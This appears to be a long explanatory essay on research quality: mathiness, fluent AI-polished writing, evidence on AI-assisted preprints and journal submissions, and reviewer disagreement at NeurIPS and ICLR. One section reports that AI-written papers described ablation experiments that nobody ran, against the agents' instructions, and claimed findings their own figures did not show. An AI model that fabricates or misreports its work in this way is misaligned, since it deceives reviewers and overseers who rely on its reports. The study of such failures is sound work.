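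Romer's clearest example is a 2010 model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott with a variable called "location", which has no unit and doesn't refer to anything a person could observe. McGrattan and Prescott state, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old child, which can't be answered from the model.

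Another example is more technical. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll had a model in which an economy keeps growing at a rate γ, but only under an assumption that is hard to justify. They offered an alternative in which knowledge starts out limited and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β, and described the two versions as "observationally equivalent". If g is the growth rate at date T in the alternative version, the result depends on the order of the calculation:

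- Let T go to infinity first and then let β go to 0, and g approaches γ.
- Let β go to 0 first and then let T go to infinity, and g approaches 0.

Both calculations are correct. Lucas and Moll relied on the one that gives γ, which describes economies that have already had unlimited time to grow. But economists observe an economy at a particular date. If new knowledge arrives about once every 10,000 years, the economy will almost certainly not be growing in year 200, so the two versions look quite different to an observer.

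Romer blames academic politics, arguing that one group of economists uses mathiness to defend models in which no firm can set its own prices. But Romer helped to develop the rival theory, and so isn't a neutral judge. Watson, a political economist at the University of Warwick, objects that Romer treats lasting disagreement as a sign of bad faith, when people may simply hold different opinions.

Romer also predicts that if mathiness spreads, readers will stop checking equations, so authors will have no reason to do the hard work of getting them right. Readers can't easily tell mathiness from real theory without working through the equations, and they'll give up if this wastes their time too often. Language models make this more worrying because they make it easy to produce pages of plausible equations.

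### Mathematics for show in machine learning

Lipton and Steinhardt quote Romer's definition of mathiness but use the word more broadly. For Romer, mathiness serves to defend a disputed conclusion, and it sometimes hides an outright error. In machine learning, the conclusion may be sound and the mathematics may be there only to impress reviewers. When Lipton was a new PhD student, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper. The colleague didn't approve of this but thought reviewers would take the equations as a sign of technical depth.

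One form of decorative mathematics is the spurious theorem, which doesn't support the paper's main claim. Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is in the paper that introduced the Adam optimizer. The theorem is about convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, whereas training a neural network is more like finding a low point in a mountain range. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but readers would have learned little about neural networks even from a correct one, and Adam's strong experimental results didn't depend on the theorem.

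Authors also cite real theorems that don't bear on their argument. Some justify methods without guarantees by citing the "no free lunch" theorem (roughly, that no learning method is best on every possible problem), but the theorem doesn't rule out methods with guarantees. Other statements look mathematical but are imprecise. One influential paper cited a result that in high dimensions, local minima (low points that aren't the lowest overall) are "likely to have an error very close to" the best possible. Lipton and Steinhardt couldn't tell whether this meant that the gap disappears as the number of dimensions grows or that it is small in typical cases.

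### An equation that meant nothing

Equations can impress readers even when they make no sense. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited online, rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each person, Eriksson randomly chose one abstract and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

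| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, the "other" group and the whole sample. People who had read more than a hundred research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between ten and a hundred.

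The overall effect is small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Most participants had a master's degree rather than a PhD, and they got 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they probably took less care than reviewers would. Eriksson also didn't test whether mathematical training made the scientists less susceptible, and they differ from the other groups in many other ways.

The result may not apply to machine learning, where most reviewers know some mathematics and might well spot a meaningless equation. A spurious theorem is harder to dismiss because it is meaningful and may be true. Deciding whether it matters can take longer than skipping it.

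### Terms that suggest too much

A definition can't be false, which makes misused language especially hard to catch. If a team defines "understanding" as scoring 90% on its test, a model that scores 91% understands by definition. Lipton and Steinhardt give the real example of "reading comprehension", which was once a grand challenge of AI but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. A later study of one of these datasets, made from news stories, found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several.

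Comparisons with people can mislead in the same way. One widely reported paper described a program as classifying skin cancer at "dermatologist level". The program did well on test images similar to those it had trained on, but dermatologists have to deal with unpredictable changes and a wide variety of circumstances.

Authors can also take over a term that already has a precise meaning. "Covariate shift" originally meant that the inputs to a model change while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. "Internal covariate shift", in the batch normalization paper, is a looser use of the term, and in 2018 a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed that paper first. Other terms, such as "interpretability", cover so many ideas that two papers can seem to disagree when they are about different things.

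### The case for fast, loose work

Several people who read drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper objected that careless research might still be the fastest way to make progress. They compared it to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes quick, noisy steps and tends to reach a good solution sooner than one that calculates each step exactly. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition supports this view. It combined several techniques without ablations, and later work showed that some of them were unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that delaying publication for ablations would probably have been a mistake.

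Lipton and Steinhardt accept this, and say they would rather see a good idea published in a paper that falls short of their standards than not published at all. They also grant that some researchers may be better at inventing methods and others at explaining why they work. But they note that many of the papers behind deep learning's success reported careful experiments, and that meeting their standards often takes only a few extra days.

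How thoroughly a paper needs to explain an improvement should depend on the improvement's size. A huge improvement is useful even if nobody knows its cause, because others can copy the whole system and investigate later. When the gain is only two points, readers need to know its cause to get much out of the paper. Standards can also be too high, as in economics, where they can delay a single paper by years.

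### What AI systems repeat

The clearest recent evidence about AI systems concerns weak baselines, which make improvements look larger than they are. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes an automated search that made a program run 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. It also reports that a speedup announced by the AI company Sakana fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when the same code was given a fairer comparison.

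*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) finds that reviewers of low-scoring AI-generated papers complained more often than reviewers of high-scoring ones about weak baselines, thin statistics and too few checks of how results depend on settings. The finding is partly circular, because a reviewer who notices a weak baseline will usually give a lower score.

AI agents may also tune too little. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that simple advice about tuning improved the scores of the agent AIDE on most of nine competitions. An agent that doesn't tune its own method properly may not tune the baseline properly either.

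AI systems sometimes go further and invent ablations, which is fabrication and worse than slop. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found AI-written papers that described extra experiments nobody had run, even though the writing agent had instructions not to. The invented experiments were often in the ablation or analysis sections, where reviewers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. The papers also reported findings that weren't evident in their own figures.

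The evidence on mathiness is much thinner. *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (2025) tested four leading models of the time, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on writing a short paper with a new mathematical result and an experiment. The papers were mostly clear and well structured, but all had flaws in precision and understanding. The test didn't measure whether any of the mathematics was decorative, and AI has since proved far harder results. The "resonance graph" that turned out to be an existing network of answers is a good example of a misused term, but nobody seems to have counted how often AI systems coin such names compared with people.

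Unexplained tuning may be less of a problem for newer agents than the history of the field suggests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested this by restricting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to tuning, with the same computing budget as the unrestricted agent. Tuning alone produced only a small fraction of the unrestricted agent's gains. On Mars-Bench, the unrestricted agent gained more than ten times as much as the restricted one because it had replaced the underlying model. Half of the twenty baselines also came from papers whose authors had already tuned them.

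*RSI-Forge* (2026) has agents try to improve on the methods in published papers, and at least one agent beat the reproduced method in 68 of 120 cases. Agents did something besides tuning in 95% of successful sessions, but that includes repairing code that wouldn't run, and many of these sessions also involved tuning. The sessions are labeled by what the agents did, which doesn't show what caused the improvement. Finding the cause would take an ablation for each session.

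## Why fluent writing hides weak research

A reviewer may need hours to discover that a paper's baseline was badly tuned, or that its method is an old one with a new name. Before that, somebody usually decides within a few minutes whether the paper deserves those hours, and the writing affects that decision. Smooth text is easier to take in, and people tend to mistake that ease for truth or quality. Smooth text also used to take a lot of work to write, so it was a sign that the authors had been careful.

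### Easy to read, easy to believe

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take something in. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true.

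A sentence can also seem deep when nobody meant anything by it. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked students to rate how profound they found sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which a computer had assembled at random from impressive words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". However, people asked to rate how profound a sentence is will probably assume that somebody meant something by it. A reviewer has more reason than these students had to ask what the writer meant.

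The most famous experiment of this kind was a lecture in the early 1970s. Psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference heard an actor, presented as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". He knew nothing about the subject, but they asked many questions, liked his answers and gave him excellent marks, according to Significance. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists three audiences, with 55 people in total. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who ran the experiment, concluded that satisfied students may have little more than "the illusion of having learned", according to Education Week (2014).

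Other researchers soon questioned this interpretation. No audience got a dull version of the lecture or one with real content, so the marks couldn't be compared with anything. A later study of 207 students, which Discover describes, varied both the delivery and the amount of content. Students gave better ratings to lectures that covered more only when the delivery was dull. Those who watched the engaging lectures also did better on a 26-question test, so the engaging delivery did more than affect ratings.

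Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students. Each group rated the lecture highly, but the students said they had enjoyed it, not that they had learned anything from it. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of the lecture, with a mixed result. If reviewers are like these students, asking them on the review form what they learned from a paper may expose an empty one that an overall score would miss.

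### The same papers, before and after editing

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) studied a setting much closer to peer review than a lecture is. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, and two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper. One editor improved the structure, mainly of the introduction, and the other polished the sentences. The editors weren't economists, so the students checked that the edits hadn't changed the meaning.

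Thirty economists with PhDs then each judged five original papers and five different edited ones, without knowing that anyone had edited them. Only six guessed afterwards that the study was about writing. A separate group of 18 writing experts confirmed that the edited versions were better written, by 0.6 standard deviations. The economists' judgements changed as follows, with an asterisk for changes that are significant at the 5% level:

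| Economists' judgement | All papers | Poorly written originals | Well-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | +0.20* | +0.29* | +0.12 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference, in points | +8.4* | +11.1* | +5.8 |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it, in points | +4.1* | +5.1 | +3.0 |
| Chance of rejecting it without review, in points | −5.1 | −6.0 | −4.2 |

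The research was the same in both versions, so the writing alone raised the scores. Editing seems to have helped the poorly written papers more, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

It's less clear that the writing misled anyone. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, so a clearer introduction may have helped them find a real contribution they would otherwise have missed. The experiment can't separate this effect from a feeling that a well-written paper must be good. Two of the three researchers worked for the consultancy that did the editing, which has an interest in showing that editing helps, although the team registered its plan in advance.

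According to Feld and colleagues, only one earlier experiment had scientists rate rewritten papers, and it had the opposite result. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the clearer versions lower. Armstrong used very few papers and no professional editor, but his result fits Eriksson's finding that a meaningless equation can make an abstract more impressive. Both clarity and difficulty may impress readers, and a language model can write clear or dense prose on request.

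### What polish used to be worth

Even a reader immune to all this had a good reason to pay attention to the writing. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that a degree can tell an employer something about an applicant even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as capable people find the degree easier to get. Good prose worked in a similar way. Authors who had spent years on a problem could usually explain it precisely, while those who had rushed the research had often rushed the writing too. Prose was never a reliable sign, since plenty of excellent scientists write badly.

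Suppose that a quarter of the papers a journal receives are good. Of the good papers, 90% are polished, and of the weak ones, 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a polished paper is good:

P(good | polished) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.45 = 0.5

An editor who knows only that a paper is polished can therefore double its chance of being good, from 0.25 to 0.5. Now suppose that language models let the authors of weak papers polish 90% of them as well:

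P(good | polished) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.9 = 0.25

This is the same as the share of good papers overall, so the polish has become uninformative. Here are the numbers for 1,000 papers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and good | 225 | 225 |
| Polished and weak | 225 | 675 |
| Unpolished and good | 25 | 25 |
| Unpolished and weak | 525 | 75 |

An editor who read only polished papers used to have to read 450 to find 225 good ones, and now has to read 900 to find as many. Bad writing no longer helps the editor spot weak papers either, because an unpolished paper's chance of being good has risen from about 5% to 25%, the same as any other paper's.

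If easier writing also doubles the number of weak papers in the example, from 750 to 1,500, the chance that a polished paper is good falls to 14%. If the number of weak papers instead stays at 750, but heavy use of language models means that 97% of them are polished, compared with 90% of good papers, polish becomes a slight warning sign. A polished paper then has a 24% chance of being good, and an unpolished one has a 53% chance, because so few weak papers are still unpolished.

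An editor who learned the job before 2022 may still treat a polished paper as if it had a 50% chance of being good research. Knowing the new odds might not correct this if smooth text still feels more convincing.

### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Of these, 1.2 million came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (mostly social science and law).

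To detect AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choice with the originals'. They used the difference to estimate the share of sentences in a newer abstract that AI had written or changed, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if that share was above 10%. After their first AI-assisted paper, authors posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, relative to authors who hadn't started using AI. These figures depend a lot on the cutoff. When the researchers raised it to 50%, the bioRxiv increase fell to 16%, perhaps because many lighter users of AI now counted as non-users.

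For the writing itself, they used the Flesch Reading Ease score with its sign reversed, so that harder texts score higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. With 23 words per sentence and 2.0 syllables per word, it scores about −14. Longer words account for most of the difference, so replacing "use" with "utilize" raises the score. The editors in Feld and colleagues' experiment had instructions to remove such wording. The score therefore measures a formal, academic style rather than good writing.

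Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for a preprint's quality. They could check this only for the roughly 270,000 preprints, out of 2.1 million, posted since the start of 2023. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but the opposite was true among AI-assisted papers, whose abstracts were more complex on average.

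The reversal is statistically clear but small. By the slopes that Kusumegi and colleagues report, if an arXiv paper has an even chance of publication, raising its complexity by 20 points, as in the example above, changes that chance to about 52% if the authors wrote it without AI and about 45% if they used AI. After adjusting for the paper's field and the month it appeared, the figures are about 51% and 49%. That difference is too small for an editor to use in sorting papers.

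The adjustment matters because a preprint from May 2024 had only weeks to get into a journal, and AI use was growing, so AI-assisted papers had less time on average. Kusumegi and colleagues also checked all 7,243 reviewed submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, using 28,000 reviews. These submissions had the same deadline and all received scores, so the short publication window didn't affect this comparison. The reversal appeared there too, but was again small. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 20-point increase in writing complexity was associated with a score about 0.1 higher for papers written without AI and 0.06 lower for AI-assisted ones.

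Kusumegi and colleagues detected AI use from abstracts, which can misclassify papers because an author can write the abstract by hand and have a model write everything else, or the other way round. When they ran the same detector on introductions, the results correlated only moderately with those for abstracts (0.59 on arXiv and 0.45 on bioRxiv). But random errors of this kind usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so they probably didn't create the reversal.

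Self-selection is harder to rule out. Authors chose whether to use AI, and how much. Someone with a strong result might ask a chatbot to fix a few sentences, while someone with little to report might let it write everything. Complex writing in an AI-assisted paper could then mostly reflect how much of it the AI wrote. Two other habits of language models fit this explanation. AI-assisted arXiv abstracts had more promotional words and more than twice the share of a certain kind of "-ing" clause. Both were associated with a lower chance of publication in AI-assisted papers, but not in the others. The reversal was much weaker for sentence length alone.

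Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions", which goes further than their data. They measured quality by whether papers got through peer review, so a weak paper whose style fooled the reviewers would count as good. If anything, the reversal suggests that reviewers often weren't fooled. The data better support the conclusion that formal prose no longer helps to predict which papers will get through.

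All of this evidence also dates from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models can write plainly when asked, so an author who asks for plain prose might avoid both the high complexity scores and the detector.

### What one journal's editors saw

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. It scored each abstract from 0 to 100% with Pangram, a commercial AI detector that rarely mistakes human writing for AI. Submissions rose by 42% from a nearly two-year period before ChatGPT could have had much effect to the same period two years later. Papers with signs of AI writing accounted for the whole increase, and papers with little or no AI became less common.

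Editors at the journal can reject a paper at the desk, meaning without sending it to reviewers. The best result a new submission can normally hope for is an invitation to revise and resubmit. After ChatGPT's release, the outcomes were:

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected at the desk | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
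| 70% or more | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did no harm, and the slightly better results for papers in the 15–30% group could be due to chance. Heavily AI-written papers did much worse, even compared with equally readable papers. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were reacting to weak research and probably didn't recognise the AI writing. But editors may well have recognised it in the later years, when many academics had learned to spot the style and some disliked it on principle.

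When they compared papers by the same author, those with more AI writing were not significantly more likely to be rejected. This suggests that self-selection explains much of the pattern, and that AI writing may be more common among authors whose papers would have done badly anyway. But the comparison could easily miss a real effect if few authors submitted both papers with a lot of AI writing and papers with little. Publication incentives may explain who these authors are. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more at business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts.

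Gartenberg and colleagues use the same reading-ease score as Kusumegi and colleagues but interpret it the opposite way, treating hard-to-read text as bad writing. They report that AI has made the journal's submissions worse. AI-written abstracts had longer words and more jargon, but also less hedging and more specifics such as numbers. Easier-to-read papers were slightly less likely to be rejected before peer review at this journal, while among the human-written preprints, harder-to-read ones were slightly more likely to be published. Readers apparently disagree about which style is a good sign, which is another reason not to treat either score as a measure of quality.

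Editors can often recognize weak research even when the writing is fluent, but they have to read the paper first. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written papers rarely got past the editors. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, nearly all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 papers a year.

Reviewers also seem to be looking for shortcuts. More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews show some AI writing. AI-written reviews paid more attention to theory and less to data than other reviews of the same paper, even after allowing for each reviewer's habits. But reviewers need to look closely at the data to catch a weak baseline or an unexplained gain. Gartenberg and colleagues found no sign that these reviews had changed editors' decisions.

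Less selective journals may be more likely to accept heavily AI-written papers. Of the 412 such papers that *Organization Science* had rejected, 1.9% had already appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of the rejected papers with little or no AI writing. None were in selective journals. But 1.9% is only about eight papers, and many of the others were probably still under review elsewhere.

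### Who gains when polish is cheap

Judging papers by their prose was always unfair to some authors. Of the 22 PhD students whose papers Feld and colleagues edited, only four were native speakers of English. In the 1,000-paper example, an editor who looked only at polished papers would have missed 25 good ones. If the authors had found English harder and polished only half of their good papers, the editor would have missed 125. Language models can polish the prose of those papers so that editors don't miss them, though they make all the other papers harder to sort.

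Authors who aren't native speakers do seem to use them this way. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output on bioRxiv by 89%, compared with 40% for authors with European names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Software that guesses ethnicity from names is a crude way to identify who struggles with English, but the gap is large.

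More preprints don't necessarily lead to more acceptances. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language had a desk rejection rate about 32 points higher than other teams, after adjusting for readability and AI use. AI writing was associated with a similar increase in desk rejections for both groups. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI isn't narrowing the gap. Their data can't really show this, because they don't include the same paper with and without AI help. A team whose paper would have been unreadable without a chatbot might have gained a lot and still been turned down for its topic or methods. Feld and colleagues' experiment did compare versions of the same paper, and the authors with the worst writing gained from editing. But those editors spent hours on each paper and asked the authors what they meant, which is very different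 from pasting a draft into a chatbot.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and universities once they can't rely on the writing. That could make peer review less fair again, but they have no data on whether this shift is happening. Personal connections already helped authors before ChatGPT. Feld and colleagues cite a study of the *Journal of Human Resources* by Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, which found that having once been an editor's colleague raised an author's chance of avoiding desk rejection by 3.7 percentage points. Many journals limit the influence of reputation and connections by hiding authors' names from reviewers, but the editors who make the first decision can usually see the names, and STOC's new rules make them public.

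## How far reviewers agree on what a paper contributes

How much a paper contributes can't be measured directly, so anyone who builds a measure of research quality has to check it against people's judgements. The check is weak if those people disagree with each other. *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains a model to review papers, is a typical case. Three experts and a model graded the same 226 points from reviews of seven papers. The model agreed with the experts slightly more (0.624) than the experts agreed with each other (0.597). This is a success by the usual standard, which is only as reliable as the experts' agreement with each other.

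A review score depends partly on the paper and partly on who happened to review it. The best evidence about the size of the second part, called reviewer noise, comes from two experiments at NeurIPS.

### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the NeurIPS programme in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees by chance, and divided the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, by hand so that both sides had the right expertise. A paper got into the conference if either committee accepted it. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they give the results for the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

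| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. (The main text prints 25.0%, but the appendix has the right figure.) Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of them. The counts in the table give an agreement coefficient of 0.33.

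Cortes had predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, so the total didn't surprise them much. Other researchers were bothered by how often the committees disagreed about accepted papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time, so a second run of the conference would have replaced about half of its programme. That figure is rough because it is based on so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between about 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a second run.

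### How much of a score is opinion

To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to about 6,000 review scores from the whole conference. The score that reviewer j gives to paper i is

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the part that all reviewers of paper i share, which the model treats as the paper's quality. The offset b_j measures how generous reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is reviewer j's individual opinion of paper i. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for individual opinion.

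The organisers could correct for how generous each reviewer is, since a harsh reviewer is harsh on every paper. About half of the variation in the corrected scores would then come from the quality of the papers, and about half from individual reviewers' opinions.

Averaging several reviews should cancel out some of this. With three reviewers, the opinion variance falls to 1.27 / 3, or about 0.42, and the average scores from two committees should correlate at

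1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. The gap is about three standard errors, too much to put down to luck. Cortes and Lawrence describe 0.55 as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviews. They derive the model in detail in their appendix but leave out the averaging step.

Their simulation of the conference does average three reviews, but it also overestimates agreement. It predicts that the committees would share about 63% of their accepted papers, while the observed figure was 50%. Their paper notes that this difference is within statistical error and that the simulation leaves out the discussions behind the real decisions. But a correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores would explain the 50% without relying on chance. If those scores follow a bell curve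 and each committee accepts its top quarter, the committees would share about 51% of their picks.

The 0.55 figure implies that two single reviews of a paper would correlate at about 0.29. Opinion would then make up around 70% of a corrected score, not half.

One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews, and some change their scores to match. The model treats the resulting agreement as an effect of the paper's quality, although a different committee might have converged on a different score. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, raises this problem with scores from ICLR. Such influence may not explain the 2014 gap, because Cortes and Lawrence first described their calibration in a blog post dated 2 August, two days before authors began replying to reviews. If the published variances come from that early fit, something else, such as area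 chairs picking like-minded reviewers, made reviewers of the same paper agree too closely.

### The 2021 repeat

By 2021, NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers thought that reviewing had become more random. That year's organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers and didn't tell the committees about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found almost the same level of disagreement:

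| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation of average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The agreement coefficient, worked out from the 2021 counts, is 0.34.

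The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for a talk (an "oral") or a "spotlight". In 88.8% of cases where one committee picked a paper for either, the other committee did not. The two committees made 54 such picks between them, and in 26 cases the other committee rejected the paper. So a paper picked by one committee had a 52% chance of being accepted by the other, hardly better than the 49% for an ordinary accepted paper. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that the committees were picking papers that anyone would recognise as excellent.

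Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They got answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, the area chair still agreed with their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some of the remaining disputes were about how valuable the contribution was. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work. Whole committees can thus miss similarity to earlier work, the fault that Gupta and Pruthi's experts were looking for in AI-written proposals.

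Some authors skewed the results slightly by putting more effort into answering the more favorable set of reviews. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores.

### Authors who disagree about their own papers

Authors know their own papers better than a busy reviewer who skims them, but they also disagree about which papers contribute more. The 2021 organisers asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution, and Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. When two co-authors both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which one contributed more 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings. Authors disagreed with the conference about as often. When it accepted one of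 an author's papers and rejected another, the author ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that papers have a "true quality". That may go too far, because two papers from the same team are often about equally good, and people who can't agree on how to rank them might still agree that both are better than an empty one. Co-authors may also favour whichever paper they did most of the work on, and the survey received only about a third of the possible rankings. Still, it asked the people who knew the papers best specifically about contribution, so careless reading can't be the only cause of disagreement.

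### Weak papers and strong papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers had received. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for those the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

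They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The evidence is stronger for the claim about good papers. Accepted papers' scores cover a narrow range, which makes any correlation with later influence harder to see, but scores that don't predict it are still a poor guide to which accepted papers matter. The claim about poor papers rests on a weak correlation in a sample that leaves out nearly half of the rejected papers. Rejections also look more consistent than acceptances mainly because there are more of them. In 2014, the second committee confirmed about 82% of the first one's rejections, but committees choosing at random would have confirmed 75%.

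Citations are an imperfect check as well, since a modest paper on a fashionable topic can collect hundreds. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' stated confidence, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this reflects clarity, because a paper that is easy to understand makes reviewers more confident and is also easier to cite.

Other evidence supports the idea that people agree more easily about bad papers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) examined pairs of reviewers who had reviewed the same two papers at NeurIPS (then called NIPS). When both papers were among the 30% with the highest average scores, the reviewers preferred the same one about as often as chance would predict. They agreed more when the comparison included weaker papers. This is surely partly because the top papers are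 closer in quality.

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained models to predict conference decisions from the papers alone. Every model they tested did little better than guessing on papers with middling scores, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 were reliable only on the lowest-rated papers.

Agreement on low scores is only mildly encouraging for anyone hoping that reviewers will catch slop, because it doesn't show that they agree on which papers contribute little. The lowest score on the 2014 NeurIPS form, a 1, was for papers that were "Trivial or wrong or known", so a paper full of errors and a correct paper with nothing new in it could both get one. A correct, well-written paper that adds little probably gets a middling score more often than a 1, and reviewers are least consistent about middling scores.

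### Has reviewing become noisier?

Some people expect reviewer noise to grow as submissions increase, because each reviewer has less time. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) build this assumption into a model of peer review and support it with estimates of noise at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, when its submissions grew about 24-fold.

Huang studied the same years and came to a different conclusion. ICLR publishes its review scores, so Huang could use 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers, but no paper had two committees. The method therefore simulates them:

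1. For each year, a statistical model separates the variation in scores into paper quality and reviewer noise.
2. A second model learns from past decisions how likely a paper with given scores is to get in.
3. The simulation draws two new sets of reviews for each paper and checks whether the decisions match.

Paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers when they had as many reviewers as ICLR used, which is close to the NeurIPS results.

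The first calculation also showed disagreement rising, by 0.62 percentage points a year with two reviewers per committee, but it left out papers that their authors had withdrawn before a decision. The share of these papers grew from zero in the 2017 records to 25% in 2025. Authors mostly withdraw papers with bad reviews, which almost any committee would reject. For example, if every committee would reject 25 of 100 papers, and committees disagree about 30% of the other 75, they disagree about 22.5% of all 100. If those 25 papers are withdrawn, the rate rises to 30% even though reviewers are no less consistent.

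When Huang put the withdrawn papers back, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance. It disappeared without 2017, which had the fewest papers and no recorded withdrawals. ICLR also went from about three reviews per paper to about four in 2021, which would have offset part of any real increase.

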